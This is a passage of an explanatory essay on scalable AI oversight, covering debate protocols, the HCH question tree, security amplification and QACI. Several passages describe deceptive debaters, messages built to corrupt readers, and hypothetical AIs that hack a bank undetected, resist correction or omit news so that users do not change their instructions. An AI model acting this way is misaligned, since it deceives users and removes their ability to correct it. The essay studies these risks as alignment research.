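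A second theorem covers the case where an honest deliberator can sometimes fail. If a number of bits proportional to log n, sent over a fixed number of rounds, could prove that satisfiability problems have solutions, the *polynomial hierarchy* would collapse to its second level. The hierarchy is a sequence of problem classes that most theorists believe get harder at every level. If a somewhat larger number of bits, any fixed power of log n, were enough, the consequence would be similar but less drastic.

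These theorems describe how the budget must grow with the size of the problem, so they can't give a minimum number of bits for a particular set of 300 projects. They are also weaker evidence against intermediate budgets. If √n bits were enough, the proof that no solution exists could take about 2^√n steps to check. The existence of such a proof would be surprising, but not nearly as surprising as that of a short one.

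Goldreich and colleagues found exactly which problems have one-bit proofs. Let p be the probability that the asker accepts a true claim and q the highest probability that the asker accepts a false one. If 1 > p² > q > p/2, the problems with one-bit proofs are exactly those with *statistical zero-knowledge* proofs, which convince the asker of a claim and reveal almost nothing else. Each of these problems can be restated as deciding whether two random processes produce clearly different results or nearly the same ones, as in the test with the shuffled networks. If q is below p/2, a one-bit proof works only for problems that the asker could solve without it.

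The limits assume that a dishonest deliberator might have unlimited computing power. Joe Kilian showed in 1992 that a proof can take far less communication if the deliberator's computing power is limited. His method needs hash functions, which turn a long text into a short fingerprint, and assumes that no feasible computation can find two texts with the same fingerprint. The deliberator can then prove that a satisfiability problem has a solution while both sides together send only a power of log n bits. It commits to a long proof by sending the proof's fingerprint, then reveals the few parts that the asker picks. This could work against an ordinary oracle AI, but it is less reassuring for an idealized deliberator, which by definition may have far more computing power than the assumption allows.

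### Long answers, and long texts that the asker barely reads

Without a tight cap, an untrusted deliberator can prove far more. Adi Shamir completed the proof that IP = PSPACE, where IP is the set of problems with interactive proofs and PSPACE is the set of problems that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, even if it needs exponential time. For example, a deliberator can prove that a satisfiability problem has no solution, so the foundation would no longer have to take a "no" on trust. But the replies can take any polynomial number of bits, and Goldreich and colleagues showed, under a plausible assumption, that some problems need many rounds.

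The PCP theorem (for "probabilistically checkable proofs") reduces how much of a proof the asker has to read. A spot check of an ordinary solution would almost always miss a single mistake in a million lines. The theorem provides a way to encode a solution so that a false proof has errors throughout, and an asker who reads just three randomly chosen bits has a fixed chance of finding one. But the deliberator has to write out the whole encoded proof before learning which bits the asker will read, which is impossible in an answer limited to ten digits.

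In AI debate, a second deliberator chooses what the asker should read. Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026), in *Debate is efficient with your time*, worked out how many bits the asker must read. Suppose a question comes down to a calculation with a million elementary steps. One debater, Alice, writes down the result of every step, a million bits in all. The other, Bob, may point to one step that he says is wrong. If Alice's final result is false, at least one step must be wrong and Bob can point to it. If all her steps are correct, there is no wrong step for him to point to. The asker can therefore settle the question by reading about 23 bits, of which about 20 are Bob's pointer and three are the result of the disputed step and its two inputs.

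In general, the number of bits the method needs is log₂ of the number of steps, plus three. This can't be improved much. The asker's choice of what to read next depends on the bits it has already read, so with 20 bits it can reach at most about a million different places in the input. If the answer depends on every bit of a million-bit input, the asker therefore needs about 20 bits. Choosing places at random would save at most three. The paper also proves that a number of bits proportional to log n is enough for every problem that a debate of polynomial length can settle.

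These figures assume that both debaters have unlimited computing power and that the asker can check a step mechanically. Nobody can write out human judgement as a step-by-step program, so a calculation that uses it has to consult it as a black box, and both IP = PSPACE and the PCP theorem fail for calculations that can do this. Brown-Cohen and colleagues (2024) designed debates that still work in this setting. An honest debater needs only slightly more time than solving the problem alone would take, and the number of human judgements doesn't grow with the length of the problem. For a contract written by an AI, a person might have to judge only a few sentences. The debaters must be able to predict human judgements and to write out their reasoning in steps that a person could check with enough time.

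A further difficulty is the obfuscated arguments problem, in which a dishonest debater gives an argument with a flaw that the other debater can't find in a reasonable time. Li, Xun and colleagues (2026), in *How to Have a Sensitive Debate*, address this by letting one debater, Bob, object if the other, Alice, makes a fragile argument. Suppose Alice defends a claim that is true if most of 99 papers are sound and support it. If she says that 66 of them do, and the claim is false, she must have misdescribed at least 17. Bob can then check one of the 66 at random, with at least a 1 in 4 chance of picking a misdescribed paper. But if she says that only 50 do, a single misdescribed paper could reverse the outcome, and Bob might have to check all 50 to find it. Under the new rules, Alice loses if Bob shows that her argument is this fragile.

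If every argument is as sturdy as the first and the debate goes three levels deep, one run has at least a 1 in 64 chance of reaching a false statement that a person can judge. Repeating the debate raises the chance as high as necessary. Searching every branch would involve 99³ statements, or nearly a million. Li and colleagues also proved that no protocol can do much better if it treats human judgement as a black box.

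Real judges have had mixed results with debate. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) reports one condition in which reading a debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy as a judge from 84.9% to 90.4%. Claude Sonnet 4's accuracy fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, although that drop could be chance (p = 0.068). A single adviser may be worse than a debate. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) summarizes three earlier studies in which one AI model argued for an answer and a weaker judge questioned it. When the adviser had to defend the wrong answer half the time, judges were less accurate than after a debate. Many of the human judges' mistakes happened because the adviser obscured the relevant evidence.

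### Ten questions between two language models

The theorems cover the best possible asker and deliberator. Rinberg and colleagues tested real ones in the paper that also measured how far a language model's answers shrink. Claude Haiku was the asker, and the larger Claude Opus was the deliberator. Haiku attempted a problem, then wrote ten yes/no questions about its solution, such as whether its approach to a certain step was correct. Opus answered them, and Haiku revised its solution.

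Opus's side only has to send the ten answers, because it can generate the same questions by running an identical copy of Haiku. The answers can take up less than ten bits. For example, if Haiku can predict that 80% of them will be "yes", each carries about 0.72 bits on average.

The main results come from a version in which Haiku wrote all ten questions at once. It based them on its first attempt, before seeing any answers, so it couldn't follow up a surprising "no".

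The eight benchmarks covered mathematics, science and programming. Rinberg and colleagues took the problems that Opus got right and Haiku first got wrong, and measured the share that Haiku answered correctly after the exchange (the *recovery rate*). This rate ranged from 23% to 72% on the five easier benchmarks and from 7% to 38% on the three harder ones.

These figures don't separate Opus's knowledge from the benefit of a second look. As a control, Haiku therefore also answered its own questions.

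| Benchmark | Problems | Haiku answers itself | Opus answers | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (school word problems) | 110 | 19.1% | 23.3% | +4.2 |
| MATH, algebra | 85 | 28.6% | 27.5% | −1.1 |
| MATH, geometry | 51 | 28.1% | 37.3% | +9.2 |
| MATH, number theory | 12 | 66.7% | 72.2% | +5.5 |
| GPQA (graduate-level science, multiple choice) | 15 | 40.0% | 40.0% | 0 |
| AIME (competition mathematics) | 34 | 10.8% | 6.9% | −3.9 |
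| MBPP (short Python programs) | 44 | 36.4% | 37.9% | +1.5 |
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert-level questions) | 206 | 6.5% | 7.9% | +1.4 |

Haiku recovered about 21% of the 557 problems with Opus's answers and about 19%, or nine tenths as many, by answering its own questions without any bits from Opus. Opus's answers therefore account for roughly two percentage points, and even that estimate is uncertain because several of the differences amount to only a few problems. The drop on AIME is about one problem out of 34, and the gain on Humanity's Last Exam is about three out of 206.

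Some recoveries were probably just luckier second attempts. Rinberg and colleagues sorted the problems by a single run of each model, and when Haiku simply retried AIME problems it had solved the first time, it got 59% of them wrong.

The paper is also unclear about how much help Opus had. The main text says Opus had the correct answer, while an appendix says the main results were based on Opus's own solution. A separate comparison, on a wider set of problems that included some Opus had failed, suggests that having the correct answer matters. With the correct answers available, the average recovery rate was 26.6%, against 23.9% for the control. When Opus had to rely on its own solution, the rates were 22.0% and 21.9%, so the advantage almost disappeared. That version also let a judge stop the questions early, which may explain part of the drop, but Rinberg and colleagues attributed it mainly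 to the missing answers. A foundation that needs advice is in the second situation, since nobody can give the deliberator the correct answer.

The transcripts also suggest that much of the improvement came from the exchange itself. In 31% of the recoveries, Opus answered "yes" to every question, and Haiku corrected its mistake anyway. In another 37%, most of the answers were "yes" and one or two exposed a misunderstanding. In one of these, Haiku had misread a phrase about one friend pressing a button "10 times more" than another, and asked about that phrase.

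Even a wrong answer didn't always do harm. The correct total in one word problem about a shopping trip is $16. Haiku asked whether $16 was correct and Opus answered "no", but Haiku's final answer was still right. The paper presents this exchange as Opus catching an arithmetic error.

The failures took two main forms. Sometimes a solution started from the wrong setup, and Haiku asked about every step but never about the setup itself. Opus confirmed the steps. At other times Haiku's questions were too confused to be useful. On programming problems, it asked about type hints and error handling when the bug was somewhere else.

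Asking 100 questions instead of ten raised the recovery rate on GSM8K only from 23.3% to 27.6%, and on Humanity's Last Exam the rate fell slightly, from 7.9% to 7.6%. Having Opus write the questions as well as answer them helped more, raising the rate to 13.1% on Humanity's Last Exam and to 51.5% on the programming problems. But this exchange takes more than ten bits. Haiku's side can't reproduce questions that Opus wrote, so they would have to be sent too, and a well-chosen question can reveal as much as its answer.

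Seventeen yes/no answers are enough to give a small model the first five decimal places of √17, even if it can't work them out itself. The digits form one of 100,000 possible numbers, so the first question can be whether the number is below 50,000, and each later question can halve the remaining range. Rinberg and colleagues are therefore wrong to argue that no series of yes/no questions would help such a model. An AIME answer takes ten bits, so ten questions of the same kind would have given Haiku every answer that Opus had. Haiku's questions were about its own reasoning instead, and it recovered 7%.

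## An overseer built from many people who each read little

In Haiku, all questions went to a single deliberator. In HCH, every deliberator can also ask questions. HCH is a tree of copies of one person, whom Christiano calls Hugh, and each copy answers as Hugh would if he could question further copies.

### One question down the tree and back

Ought uses the question "What is 351 × 5,019?" as an example. Suppose Hugh can add, and can multiply by round numbers, but finds this product too hard. He asks one copy of himself for 300 × 5,019 and another for 51 × 5,019. The first copy replies 1,505,700. The second asks a further copy for 50 × 5,019, receives 250,950, adds 5,019 and replies 255,969. Hugh adds the two replies and gets 1,761,669.

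Each reply adds to what the copy above has to read. Hugh reads 21 bits from the first copy and 18 from the second. With an answer cap of 20 bits, the first copy couldn't send its answer, because 20 bits can only represent numbers up to 1,048,575. In general, a copy that asks m questions under a cap of k bits reads at most mk bits of answers, plus the question it received.

A safety limit has to apply to everything a copy sees at once. Ten 27-bit answers total 270 bits, and checking every 27-bit message would not show how combinations of them might affect a reader. If a copy may see only 27 bits in total, it can receive ten answers of two bits each, which leaves seven bits for the question.

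The questions also have to get easier on the way down. If Hugh passes every question on unchanged, the copies form an endless chain in which nobody does any work. Endless chains can also make the definition ambiguous. A commenter on Christiano's essay pointed out that the copies might all return a "universal answer", a message that brainwashes its reader into returning the same message. This satisfies the definition, because each copy does what a person who received that reply would do. Christiano agreed that HCH has a unique meaning only if every chain of questions ends, and thought that someone would have to rule out bad solutions.

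The same commenter asked what a tree of ten levels could achieve if each copy had one day and ten questions. Such a tree has about 1.1 billion copies, who together do about three million years of work, but the copy at the top receives only ten answers. Christiano guessed that the tree could get roughly from knowing no calculus to general relativity, but added that most people were less optimistic. The commenter replied that one day isn't enough even to become fluent in calculus.

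### Messages that contain pointers

Christiano's guess assumed that messages could contain *pointers*, which are short labels for things stored elsewhere. A copy who receives "Sort the list #1" can pass #1 on without opening it, or open it and read a little. To sort a million items, the copies can split the list repeatedly and then merge the sorted parts. This takes about 20 million comparisons, but a copy needs to look at only two items for each one.

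In *strong HCH*, a message can also point to another copy, along with everything that copy has read so far. In Ought's notation, @1 refers to a fresh copy. When Hugh sends it a question, he gets back an answer and a new pointer, @2, which refers to the same copy after the exchange. He can ask @2 a follow-up question, or ask @1 something else, in which case the copy has no memory of the first question.

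He can also pass @2 to somebody else. If the copy behind @2 has spent a day reading about malaria vaccines, another copy can question him directly instead of relying on a 27-bit summary of what he read. Real workers can't be restored to an earlier state of mind, so Ought suggested that a different worker could take over each time and read the notes.

Pointers greatly increase what the tree can compute. Without them, a 27-bit question can take only about 134 million forms, and the tree can't take in anything larger. With them, Ought noted, the tree is *computationally universal*, meaning that given enough copies, it can carry out any computation. This is because it can simulate a Turing machine, an idealized computer that works along a tape one cell at a time. A copy can perform one step after seeing only the current cell and the machine's current state, and pointers lead to the neighbouring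 cells. Hugh still may not know which computation to run, and the tree can carry out some computations that nobody in it would understand.

Pointers can even hide the original question, which Christiano calls *meta-execution*. The top copy sees a request such as "What should an agent do when it receives #1?" and directs others to examine #1 a piece at a time. In Ought's example, #1 is a question whose first word is #2, and the first letter of #2 is #4, which is "R".

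The reply can come back in pieces just as small. A program asks for the first character of the reply, and then for the number that represents this character in a computer. It gets the number through questions with one-bit answers, such as whether the number is zero and whether it is even or odd. "R" is number 82, which the program can identify from seven even-or-odd answers by halving the number after each one and ignoring remainders. A tree that gives only one-bit answers can therefore write a text of any length, as long as the total budget is at least as large as the text.

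This would take an enormous number of questions, though many of them would be repeats. Ought proposed saving every response so that no copy has to answer the same question twice. If a copy responded without opening a pointer, the saved response remains valid whatever the pointer leads to.

### Why small questions might be safe

Christiano's main reason for wanting small messages was security. Suppose each copy has a one in a million chance per day of deciding to sabotage the project. A tree of 1.1 billion copies would then contain about 1,100 saboteurs, but other copies could outvote them, because such failures rarely coincide. Outvoting doesn't work against attacks, which corrupt every copy that reads them. *Security amplification* means combining copies into a group that is harder to attack than any of its members. Christiano's argument that this is possible has four steps:

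1. Every question has a complexity, k. The simplest question that could corrupt one person has complexity kᴬ.
2. Copies can split a complex question into simpler ones, until they reach *foundational* questions of complexity k⁰, which are too simple to split any further.
3. If k⁰ is lower than kᴬ, the group can keep splitting until every piece is too simple to contain an attack.
4. An attack on the group therefore has to be more complex than an attack on one person. Building a group out of such groups raises the required complexity again, and repeating this might eventually put attacks out of anyone's reach.

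The complexity of a question Q measures how unlikely it is to come up by chance:

k(Q) = −log₂ µ(Q)

Here µ(Q) is the probability that Christiano would produce Q if asked for a random question. Christiano might type random characters or think of something that happened recently, but would not deliberately look for an attack. Half the time, the procedure is to take a random question and pick one of the subquestions that come up in answering it.

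That last rule is what makes subquestions simpler. "When did the stock market crash?" might come up in answering whether the crash caused the Great Depression, whether it was a consequence of an earlier epidemic, or many other questions. Call these larger questions Q₁, Q₂ and so on, and suppose that each splits into N subquestions. The chance of arriving at the subquestion Q′ by this route is the chance of using the rule (1/2), times the chance of starting from one of the larger questions, times the chance of picking Q′ from its N subquestions (1/N). Other routes can only add to this, so

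µ(Q′) > Σ µ(Qᵢ) / 2N

The subquestion Q′ is simpler than the original question Q if µ(Q′) is greater than µ(Q). This is certain if Q makes up at most 1/(2N) of the total probability of all the larger questions. With N = 16, that share is 1/32. Someone who sees only the subquestion then has at most a 1 in 32 chance of guessing the original, so the subquestion omits at least log₂ 32 = 5 bits of information about it.

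Five bits is the break-even point. If each subquestion discards eight bits, the formula guarantees that complexity drops by three bits per level. Reducing a question of 100 ordinary words from about 550 bits to 27 could therefore take 175 levels. Christiano expected faster progress, because simple questions can also come up in other ways, which makes them more probable than this calculation assumes. The definition was also provisional, and he was sure it wasn't the right one.

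Some questions may not split this way. Suppose the description of Project 417 contains an argument that would turn its reader against the foundation. A subquestion that asks one copy to judge the whole description passes on nearly everything in it. The foundation is safe only if copies can judge the project from pieces too small to contain the argument.

The argument also works only if kᴬ is high enough, and Christiano could only guess that it is between 27 bits (10⁸ messages) and 100 bits (10³⁰ messages).

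The group as a whole may be unsafe even if every question is safe for its reader. A copy might split "What should I do for the user?" into "What does the user want?" and "What behaviour is best according to those values?" Each part seems harmless, but the first answer is only an estimate of what the user wants, and the behaviour that is best by that estimate may include preventing the user from correcting it. In a later discussion, Christiano suggested asking instead what to do *given* a best guess about the user's values, which leaves a reason to find out more about them.

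Eliezer Yudkowsky's *Challenges to Christiano's capability amplification proposal* (2018) makes a more general objection. It compares the tree to John Searle's Chinese Room, a thought experiment in which a person who knows no Chinese follows written rules that produce a conversation in Chinese. If the room orders from a restaurant, the person inside cannot influence the order. Similarly, if the tree understands something that no single copy does, the copies' good intentions may not affect how it uses that understanding. Christiano accepted that a large organisation of well-intentioned members can have bad aims. A reading limit may protect the members from corruption, but someone still has to show that their division of the work is safe.

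### A table that could replace the person

William Saunders (2018), in *Understanding Iterated Distillation and Amplification*, distinguished two kinds of overseer that discussions of Christiano's work had conflated. A *high-bandwidth overseer* has between 15 minutes and a day, and reads as much of the material as that allows. They can take any request in ordinary language and mainly need to be trying to help. But one corrupted copy of this overseer can spread the attack to others, and the risk grows with the number of copies. A *low-bandwidth overseer* only reads messages from a small set, which someone can check in advance, and handles anything else through pointers without reading it.

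Saunders worked out how much an overseer could read at Christiano's two figures:

| What the overseer reads | 10⁸ possible inputs | 10³⁰ possible inputs |
|---|---|---|
| Pixels in 16 shades of grey | 6 | 24 |
| Lowercase letters in any order | 5 | 20 |
| Words in any order, from a vocabulary of 10,000 | 2 | 7 |
| Words of typical English | 10 | 38 |

The last row seems too generous. Its figures are about twice the earlier estimates of five and eighteen words, and they imply less than half a bit per character, which is below the range Shannon measured.

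Saunders argued that with so few possible inputs, the person becomes unnecessary. Someone could record the person's response to every permitted input in advance and use the resulting lookup table instead. At 15 minutes per input, 10⁸ inputs would take about 12,500 working years, which a very large organisation might manage. If each response is also 27 bits long, the table takes up about 340 megabytes. Nobody could write out a table for 10³⁰ inputs, but the argument still holds in principle.

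Anyone who doubts that a tree could do a task by consulting a fixed table, however many times, should therefore also doubt that a low-bandwidth overseer could do it. Having a person in each position gives the tree only limited common sense, because a person who sees five words can apply only as much as five words call for. Saunders concluded that people would first have to work out explicit rules for reasoning, including for difficult questions in philosophy, and that an AI trained this way would learn those rules rather than learning from people how to reason.

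Translation is a hard test of this idea. The French sentence "Il m'a posé un lapin" means "He stood me up", but its literal translation is "He put a rabbit down for me". A bilingual copy who read the whole sentence would recognize the idiom, but one who saw only "un lapin" would have no reason to suspect that the sentence isn't about a rabbit. A tree could look up phrases in a dictionary of idioms, but a good translator also knows a lot about tone and context that no dictionary contains. Christiano accepted that translations would get worse, and that after enough splitting the tree might have no knowledge of French and could only recommend consulting a dictionary.

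A picture of 100 by 100 pixels in 16 shades of grey contains 40,000 bits, and an overseer limited to 27 bits can see only six of its pixels. Saunders quotes Christiano's account of a game that suggests a way around this limit. Two debaters try to convince a judge about what an image shows. One says it's a cat because it has pointed ears. If the other disagrees, the first makes a simpler claim, such as that two lines meeting at 60 degrees separate the left ear from the background. They continue until they disagree about a single pixel, which the judge then checks. After three rounds, Christiano believed that an honest debater could win quite easily, and that a tree of copies could recognize the cat by following the same claims in reverse, starting from the pixels.

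Three rounds aren't much evidence. The debaters could also see the whole image, and used their eyesight to choose their claims. A tree whose members each see six pixels can't do this, so it would have to search through a huge number of possible lines and shapes. Still, images have an advantage over idioms, because any copy can settle a disagreement about the shade of a pixel. A disagreement about whether a translation sounds rude may depend on an impression that only a fluent speaker can form, and only from the whole sentence.

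### Knowledge that people can't put into words

In *Can corrigibility be learned safely?* (2018), Wei Dai argued that the problem with translation also affects safety. Christiano wants the copies to be *corrigible*, which roughly means helping users while keeping them in control. According to Wei Dai, this requires building up a picture of the user, using it to interpret the request, and then weighing the request against the user's values and the need to keep the user in control. People can do this without being able to explain how. If their skill depends on seeing the whole request, a copy who sees only a fragment can't use it.

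An overseer built this way would take everything too literally. Language is often ambiguous, and people with a shallow understanding of it may not notice, so they may not think to ask what the user meant.

Christiano responded to the loss of skills by suggesting that the tree could learn from outside sources, including human experts. Wei Dai replied that this only moves the problem to the expert. Large amounts of material from the tree may corrupt the expert, and the tree would then learn from the corrupted answers, but if the expert sees only small pieces, the tree won't get the knowledge that depends on seeing the whole.

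In the discussion that followed, Christiano distinguished misunderstanding users from working against them. Wei Dai had imagined an AI that is told to make money and hacks into a bank without being detected, because it doesn't know that its user would object. Christiano called this a failure of competence, which a capable system could probably avoid and people could recover from. The AI would be incorrigible only if it avoided detection *because* the user would otherwise have corrected it. Christiano thought failures of that kind were much easier to prevent, because they require the AI to do something actively wrong.

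This reply is convincing for errors that users can see and correct, but less convincing for errors that reduce users' control, since the copies may need the judgement that Wei Dai was worried about to recognize such errors. For example, an AI that summarizes the news for its user could leave out whatever might lead the user to change its instructions, and a copy who sees one sentence of the summary can't tell that anything is missing.

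Saunders replied to Wei Dai that overseers who see more could be competent but might end up working against the user. Overseers who see very little might never work against the user, but they could be too incompetent to produce good results. Saunders was unsure whether any limit in between would make overseers both safe and competent enough.

Christiano later acknowledged part of the objection in *Towards formalizing universality* (2019). The essay calls a question-answering system universal, roughly, if it is better informed than any simpler computation, as judged from a particular point of view. Limiting what a person reads removes know-how that the person can use only on large inputs, so the limited system can't be universal when judged against everything that person knows. It could be judged from a less informed point of view, but then someone has to decide whether that point of view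 is good enough to ensure safety. Christiano thought this was "probably OK" but saw a danger of assuming what needed proof. The essay doesn't recommend removing the limit, because Christiano also expected people to behave badly when given arbitrarily complex inputs.

### What happened when people worked in pieces

*Solving Math Problems by Relay* (2020), by Ben Goldhaber and Owain Evans, describes an experiment on whether programmers could solve problems in relay. From September to November 2018, 103 volunteers worked on problems from Project Euler, a collection of mathematical puzzles that require some programming. Each volunteer had ten minutes to read the problem, the notes and the code so far, make some progress, and hand over to someone new.

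The players started 40 problems, spent 48 hours on them in total and solved four. Goldhaber and Evans estimated that one player working alone would need 20 to 90 minutes per problem, which would mean between 32 and 144 solutions in the same time, but they never ran that comparison. The players were also new to the format, and only 25 of the 40 problems had chains of more than five people.

The longest chain had 41 players, who worked for nearly seven hours in total. It failed at least partly because of a mistake in a single line of code, which was still there when the last player finished. No player had enough time both to understand the program and to find the mistake.

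One participant described opening a ten-page document with no clear next step and spending all ten minutes reading it. They made the most progress when an earlier player had set out a self-contained task. Writing a fast test for prime numbers, for example, took ten minutes and did not require understanding the rest of the problem. The relay limited each player's time but not the length of the notes, so reading could take up a player's whole turn. A cap on the notes would have prevented that, but players would have had to decide what the next person needed to know.

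Ought (2020) tested whether people could judge an argument when each person saw only one step. An expert read a film review by Roger Ebert and wrote a claim about it that was almost certainly true or almost certainly false. The expert then supported the claim with smaller claims and quotations from the review, whether or not the claim was true. A second expert added quotations that counted against each step. Each judge saw a single step and estimated how likely it was to hold. The method accepted the main claim only if every step passed.

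The analysis covered 2,722 judgements and 49 arguments, 24 for true claims and 25 for false ones. Precision is the share of accepted claims that were true, and recall is the share of true claims that the method accepted.

| What the judges saw | Precision | Recall | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| The main claim alone | 100% | 8% | 55% |
| The main claim with quotations | 82% | 36% | 65% |
| One step of a two-level argument | 91% | 42% | 69% |

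The perfect precision in the first row comes from only two accepted claims. When judges had to guess from the claim alone, they got 20 of 51 right. Arguments and quotations therefore helped, but the experiment couldn't show whether two levels were better than one.

The figures also depend heavily on how Ought combined the judges' estimates, and it chose the best settings for each row after seeing the results. Under a simpler rule, which accepted a step if the 25th percentile of the judges' estimates was above 50%, the two-level arguments had a precision of 60% and an accuracy of 59%, compared with an accuracy of 51% for rejecting every claim. Judges often disagreed widely about the same step.

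Some of the mistakes came from a limit on reading, which capped each quotation at 200 characters. One false claim was that a film featured high-school activists, and the supporting quotations called the characters "kids" and "brats". Ebert was being rude about people in their twenties, but this was clear only from remarks scattered through the review, so no short quotation could correct the impression. In some other cases, a 300-character quotation would have been enough. True claims failed for similar reasons. A reviewer might spend two paragraphs describing scenes that showed a film was experimental, without stating it in any single sentence.

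At one bit per character, each of these quotations could carry about 200 bits, twice the figure Christiano considered unsafe. The 27 bits that seemed safe would allow about 27 characters. Ought hoped that larger arguments with more levels would make up for short quotations, but it had tested only two levels.

Much longer chains can succeed when the task divides cleanly. *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues, 2025) describes how language models solved the Towers of Hanoi with 20 disks. The player of this puzzle moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, without putting a larger disk on a smaller one. The shortest solution takes 2²⁰ − 1 = 1,048,575 moves. In an earlier test, reasoning models that tried to write out a whole solution began to fail beyond five or six disks.

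Meyerson and colleagues gave each move to a separate model call, which received only the information it needed for that move. The position takes only about 32 bits to communicate, just above Christiano's safe figure, because each of the 20 disks is on one of three pegs and their order on a peg is fixed, which gives 3²⁰ possible positions. The rules of the puzzle are context shared by every call.

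A model that gets 1% of moves wrong would be expected to fail after about 100 moves. The system therefore kept asking for the same move until one answer was k votes ahead of every other. If each vote is right with probability p, and the wrong votes all go to the same alternative, the right answer wins with probability

1 / (1 + ((1 − p)/p)ᵏ)

With a 1% error rate and a required lead of three votes, the chance of making all 1,048,575 moves without a mistake is about 34%. A required lead of four votes raises it to 99% and takes just over four calls per move on average. The system also threw out answers in the wrong format, because Meyerson and colleagues expected those answers to be more likely to contain bad reasoning. It finished the puzzle without an error and did not need the most advanced models of the time.

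The 41 programmers had no such vote, because each inherited the faulty line and nobody rewrote it independently to see whether the versions agreed. But voting works only if the right answer is more likely than any wrong one, which isn't true after an attack or when a misleading quotation fools most judges. The puzzle also has a known solution that a short program could carry out. Meyerson and colleagues started with the puzzle already divided into single moves, and left open how a system could find such a division itself.

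## A simulated past user who returns a fixed-length file

A problem that is hard to divide among many readers might suit one person with far more time. No real person has a thousand years to spend on a question, but a mathematical definition can refer to what someone would conclude after a thousand years, even if nobody does the thinking. An AI could then try to work out that conclusion and act on it.

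### Values defined by what someone would conclude

The philosopher Nick Bostrom uses the term *indirect normativity* for giving an AI a way to find out what is valuable instead of a description of it. Christiano (2012), in *A formalization of indirect normativity*, turned the idea into a precise definition. It places a model of a real person in an imaginary environment with powerful resources and uses whatever values the person eventually settles on. For the foundation, a good project would be defined as one the director would choose after as much study as the director wanted, rather than by a list of features.

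Christiano claimed only that this was the first precise goal known to Christiano that would not *obviously* lead to terrible results if an AI pursued it without restrictions. Christiano did not consider it an adequate way to control AI.

The definition needs a mathematical model of the person. Christiano's method was to put someone in a box, record the inputs and outputs, and take the simplest model that fit them. Christiano later wrote in *What is paul-boxing?* that the box had never really been necessary and that the imaginary environment was probably the more important idea.

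The word "simplest" creates a problem that Christiano (2011) had already pointed out in *Hazards for formal specifications*: if the universe has a short description, the best model of a person's behaviour may consist mostly of that description. Such a model might predict the person's replies perfectly, but it wouldn't separate the person from everything else, so nobody could extract the person and give them more time to think.

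### From a random file to an answer

QACI allows the model to cover the whole universe, and uses a file to mark the user's place in it. A computer first generates a large random file, called the question. The user opens it, thinks for a day and sends back another file, called the answer. The AI begins pursuing its goal only after this exchange. The goal refers to what the user would have returned if the question had contained something else.

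If the director of the foundation is the user, the real file contains only noise, so there is nothing to answer. In the imagined version of the same day, the file contains a question about which projects to fund, and the director starts working on an answer. The director can tell the two cases apart because a random file would almost never contain a question.

The file has to be large so that it is unique. In a dialogue explaining the plan, Leake suggests several gigabytes. Even a one-gigabyte file has eight billion bits, and a second random file would be identical only if every bit matched by chance. A mathematical formula can therefore pick out the user by searching possible universes for this pattern, without describing what a person is.

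The first description of QACI set no limit on the size of the files. An intermediate version, *a rough sketch of formal aligned AI using QACI*, expected them to have some large but constant length. In the formal version, by Leake and Persson, a replacement question must be exactly as long as the original. The calculation goes as follows:

1. One program splits a state of the universe into the question file and everything else. A second program can put the two parts back together.
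2. The second program combines "everything else" with a different file of the same length. The result is a universe in which the user received a different question.
3. The laws of physics carry this universe forward until it contains an answer.
4. The formula reads the answer as a piece of mathematics and evaluates it.

Many pairs of programs could do the splitting and joining. The formula gives more weight to pairs that are simple and fast, and to those whose altered universes share most of their history with the original.

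Finding the answer is harder than finding the question, because nobody knows in advance what the answer will contain. Without some identifying mark, the formula would pick whatever string was easiest to find in the altered universe, such as a row of zeros. The user's computer therefore attaches a *signature*, a long string that it calculates from the answer. The replacement question doesn't need a signature, because the formula has already located the original file and only has to overwrite it.

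The first question Leake and Persson propose is "return a good scoring of actions", followed by enough zeros to fill the file. The sentence has 32 characters, so the rest of a one-gigabyte file would be 999,999,968 bytes of zeros.

### What fits in the answer

The user could return a *utility function*, a formula that rates possible worlds. Leake and Persson instead asked for a formula that rates the AI's possible actions, because they didn't think a utility function would make anything easier. Christiano had earlier discussed a similar substitution in *Indirect decision theory* but was unsure it was satisfactory, because rating outcomes might be a useful principle for organizing a whole system. The substitution matters less in QACI, where the AI chooses one action and then stops. Leake expects that action to be a computer command that builds and launches a better AI.

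Eight billion bits are not enough to rate such actions one by one. At ten bits per rating, the file can hold 800 million ratings, enough for every action up to 28 bits long. Twenty-eight bits is less than four characters of text, and a command that builds an AI would be far longer. The user therefore has to return a rule for calculating the ratings.

A short rule can refer to something enormous, including further queries. The user might return a formula that means "use whatever I would return if the question file contained these notes". The next imagined user reads the notes, works for a day and returns more notes. This repeats until a user begins a file with an agreed phrase that marks the final answer. A chain of 365,000 such queries adds up to a thousand years of work. The user can also ask for the result of a calculation that no real computer could finish to be inserted into the next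 question. Nobody has to carry out the calculation, because it is only part of the definition, and the AI's task is to guess the value the whole definition specifies.

The files can also contain software. The first description of QACI suggested that an answer could be a program, which each user improves and passes on so that the next user can absorb the accumulated work faster. A fixed length of one gigabyte hardly restricts this, since a million-line program with 40 characters per line takes up 4% of the file.

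### What passes from one day to the next

The user's reading speed limits a chain much more than the file's size does. The estimates below assume one byte per character and a user who reads for eight hours a day.

| Activity | Words in one day | Share of a one-gigabyte file | Time needed for the whole file |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading at 250 words per minute | 120,000 | 0.07% | about 4 years |
| Typing at 40 words per minute | 19,200 | 0.01% | about 26 years |

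A user who reads for two hours and spends the rest of the day thinking and writing can take in about 30,000 words. At one bit per character, that is roughly 165,000 bits, or 1/48,000 of the file's capacity. A ten-gigabyte file would not increase the number of bits the user can take in, but a longer interval would. Leake's dialogue allows about a week per query, which multiplies the word counts and the shares of the file in the table by seven.

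Software makes better use of the remaining space, because a user can run a program or search a database without reading it. But the user then has to trust software that no single person could read in the time available.

Every user in the chain also starts the day with the same memories. After a thousand years of queries, the latest user knows only what the original user knew, plus whatever they can read in a morning. A skill that takes a year of practice can never develop unless someone turns it into software. The relay in which programmers had ten minutes each had a similar problem, and some of them used up their turn reading the notes. A day is much longer, so a chain could probably make steady progress on problems where one person can state a result, check it and hand it over. Whether it could make such progress in moral philosophy, where the proposal most depends on it, is less clear,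 because a conclusion there may seem convincing only to someone who has followed all the reasoning.

### Harmful questions and broken chains

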